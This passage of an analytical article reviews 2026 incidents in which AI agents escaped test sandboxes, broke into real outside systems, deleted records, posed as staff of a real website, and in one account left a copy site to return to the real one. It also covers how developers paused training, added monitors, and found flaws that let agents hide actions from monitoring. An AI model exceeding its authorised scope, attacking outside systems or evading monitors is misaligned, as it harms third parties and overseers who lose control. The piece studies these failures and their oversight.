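- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of the exercise, which had the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
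- An unreleased research model got into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, concluding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been reckless about harm. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original session and added clearer signs that the systems were real, it stopped attacking only when those signs were unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

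Claude has also misbehaved when testers deliberately gave it internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the institute found such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%.

The rate in Anthropic's own figures is far lower. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But Anthropic counted break-ins, while the institute counted any unauthorised action, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no reason to go online. Neither figure measures how often customers' agents do such things.

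The searches also show that a clean record means little if nobody has checked it. The April incident went undetected for about three months, and the January one for about seven. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. That result is much better evidence than the lack of reported incidents before July.

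### What developers stopped and restarted

| Developer | What it stopped in 2026 | When it resumed | What it required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After two weeks, by 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | 28 August | Smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards |
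| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside partners, and briefly its own | By 31 August | Isolation, written limits and live monitoring |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks | An automated check that can block actions |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days | No internet access, and repair of weaknesses found in testing |
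| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Better behaviour than GPT-6.1 Astra's |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, in the August pauses, the company stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could safely resume. It also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and should otherwise pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial amount for a company that is short of chips.

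These measures weren't enough. On 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. About three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI had resumed training in August with better defences, but it hadn't yet shown that they could contain its most capable models.

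In September OpenAI came closer to testing that. It had teams of agents attack its sandboxes, and they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access before it resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, and the agents in July had worked on their attacks for days. Still, this was the best evidence behind any of OpenAI's resumptions, because it came from the kind of model and environment that had caused the trouble.

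OpenAI also assessed its own security fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

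Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the tests offline by default and to have the model try to escape the test environment beforehand. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved and to tell the model what it may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's own riskiest training environments were still paused, awaiting manual review or a better automated check.

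CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic also gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. This is close to the independent oversight that Barkett and colleagues found missing, though Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could presumably end it.

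The pauses were short. OpenAI's two totaled 25 days, and some work continued throughout. A short pause is long enough to repair a known weakness in a sandbox, but with models improving as fast as METR found at Anthropic, the repaired sandbox may soon have to contain a considerably stronger model.

### Another escape in October

Lessons from the summer spread slowly between companies. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. The agents were part of an experiment by Trajectory Labs, the company that had tested auto mode for Anthropic. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the case, Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give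 up.

The agents looked for administrators' login details and private test records, and some posed as Epoch's staff. In three hours, Epoch logged more than 36,000 requests to a test address. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

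The experiment combined an impossible task with internet access. Anthropic had warned about both in its August guidance, but that guidance was for people testing its unreleased models. Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents would react to an impossible task, which is a defensible reason to set one, but it had less reason to let them act on someone else's website.

The number of known cases is also growing because companies are looking for them. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity may date from before July, so more known cases don't necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse.

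### Meanwhile, in customers' products

While developers were restricting their own tests, they were giving customers' agents more freedom.

| 2026 | Testing and training | Customers' products |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops research runs that could use the internet | Anthropic drops the opt-in step for auto mode on cloud services |
| August | OpenAI pauses training; Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training | Auto mode becomes the default on most individual and team plans |
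| September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, then withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | OpenAI resumes training without internet access; METR's staff join Anthropic | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra; Anthropic announces auto mode as the default in most Claude apps |
| November | Anthropic begins its 14-day wait before new models may help build their successors | Auto mode is the default on every Claude Code plan; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

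OpenAI continued its work on customers' products during the August pause, according to Fortune. On 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the world's best model for operating computers. It had some evidence of safety from a test, built after the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0% of the time.

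That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident. But OpenAI designed the test, and a score of 0% doesn't rule out a rate that would matter at scale. If the test had 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be 3%. The good result also didn't carry over to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was holding back by late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

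A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, to paying customers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Terra kept the protections that OpenAI had built for Astra. OpenAI also reported that Terra resisted prompt injection well and was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. So OpenAI had reasons for releasing one 6.1 model and withholding another. But a comparison with the predecessor uses a baseline that changes with each release, and GPT-5.6 Terra may have often exceeded its scope.

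The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. That is welcome, but it doesn't show whether the model stays within the limits of its authority, since a model can format a budget exactly as asked after taking the figures from a folder it wasn't supposed to open.

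### Were the tests simply more dangerous?

One innocent explanation for the contrast is that developers tightened control where it had failed, which was in tests that lacked the safeguards in customers' products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* makes this distinction and notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The tests also made failures more likely by telling models to break into systems. Failures under these conditions don't necessarily mean that customers' products need tighter controls.

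Both companies have evidence that the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Its Auto-review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them.

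This makes the growth of auto mode seem more consistent with the pauses, especially where people switched to it from bypass mode. Anthropic also uses auto mode's classifiers or sandboxes on the most autonomous agents its own staff run.

But these results come from replaying known incidents, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with some new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed it because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some failures: if one agent in ten would attack outside systems in a test without safeguards, one in 1,000 would still do so with them.

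Models that customers use are also part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic acknowledged that its production models had taken harmful actions against real systems. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real use.

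The innocent explanation is most convincing for hacking, because developers have built anti-hacking safeguards into their products and few customers ask an agent to attack anything. It doesn't apply to accidents like those at Replit and Amazon. A command that deletes a database can be legitimate, so a safeguard that looks for malware won't stop it. Auto mode's classifier might stop it, but that classifier doesn't run in bypass mode.

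### Does correction stop where revenue begins?

The more worrying explanation is that developers correct themselves only where it doesn't threaten sales. Neither of OpenAI's pauses took an existing product away from customers. Anthropic's stricter rules for testers explicitly exempt customers who use models with the normal safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic went public, while OpenAI was itself raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

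Taken literally, the claim is wrong. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its flagship model during that competition, though it could have shipped the model with a warning. Training pauses also cost money because they delay the next product. Anthropic explained in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, before the July disclosures, and had paused work on most new features. It still extended auto mode to another plan in May. Replit changed the product it was selling within days of Lemkin's complaint.

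Developers delayed new products and repaired faults that upset their customers, but they didn't make existing customers' agents ask for approval more often. They had a commercial reason. Customers who never receive GPT-6.1 Astra lose nothing they were using, but they would quickly notice if their agents started asking questions again. People who might be harmed by somebody else's agent, as Hugging Face was, aren't customers in that transaction, so they can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling.

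However, adding more approval prompts would have been a poor response to most of these incidents, because people catch so few dangerous commands. It would be better to narrow what customers' agents can reach, as Replit did, or to allow bypass mode only inside a sandbox. Anthropic could find out whether such limits are needed by running its two-stage search on sessions from customers who have agreed to share their data. If it found break-ins, it would have to decide whether to restrict a product that customers already pay for.
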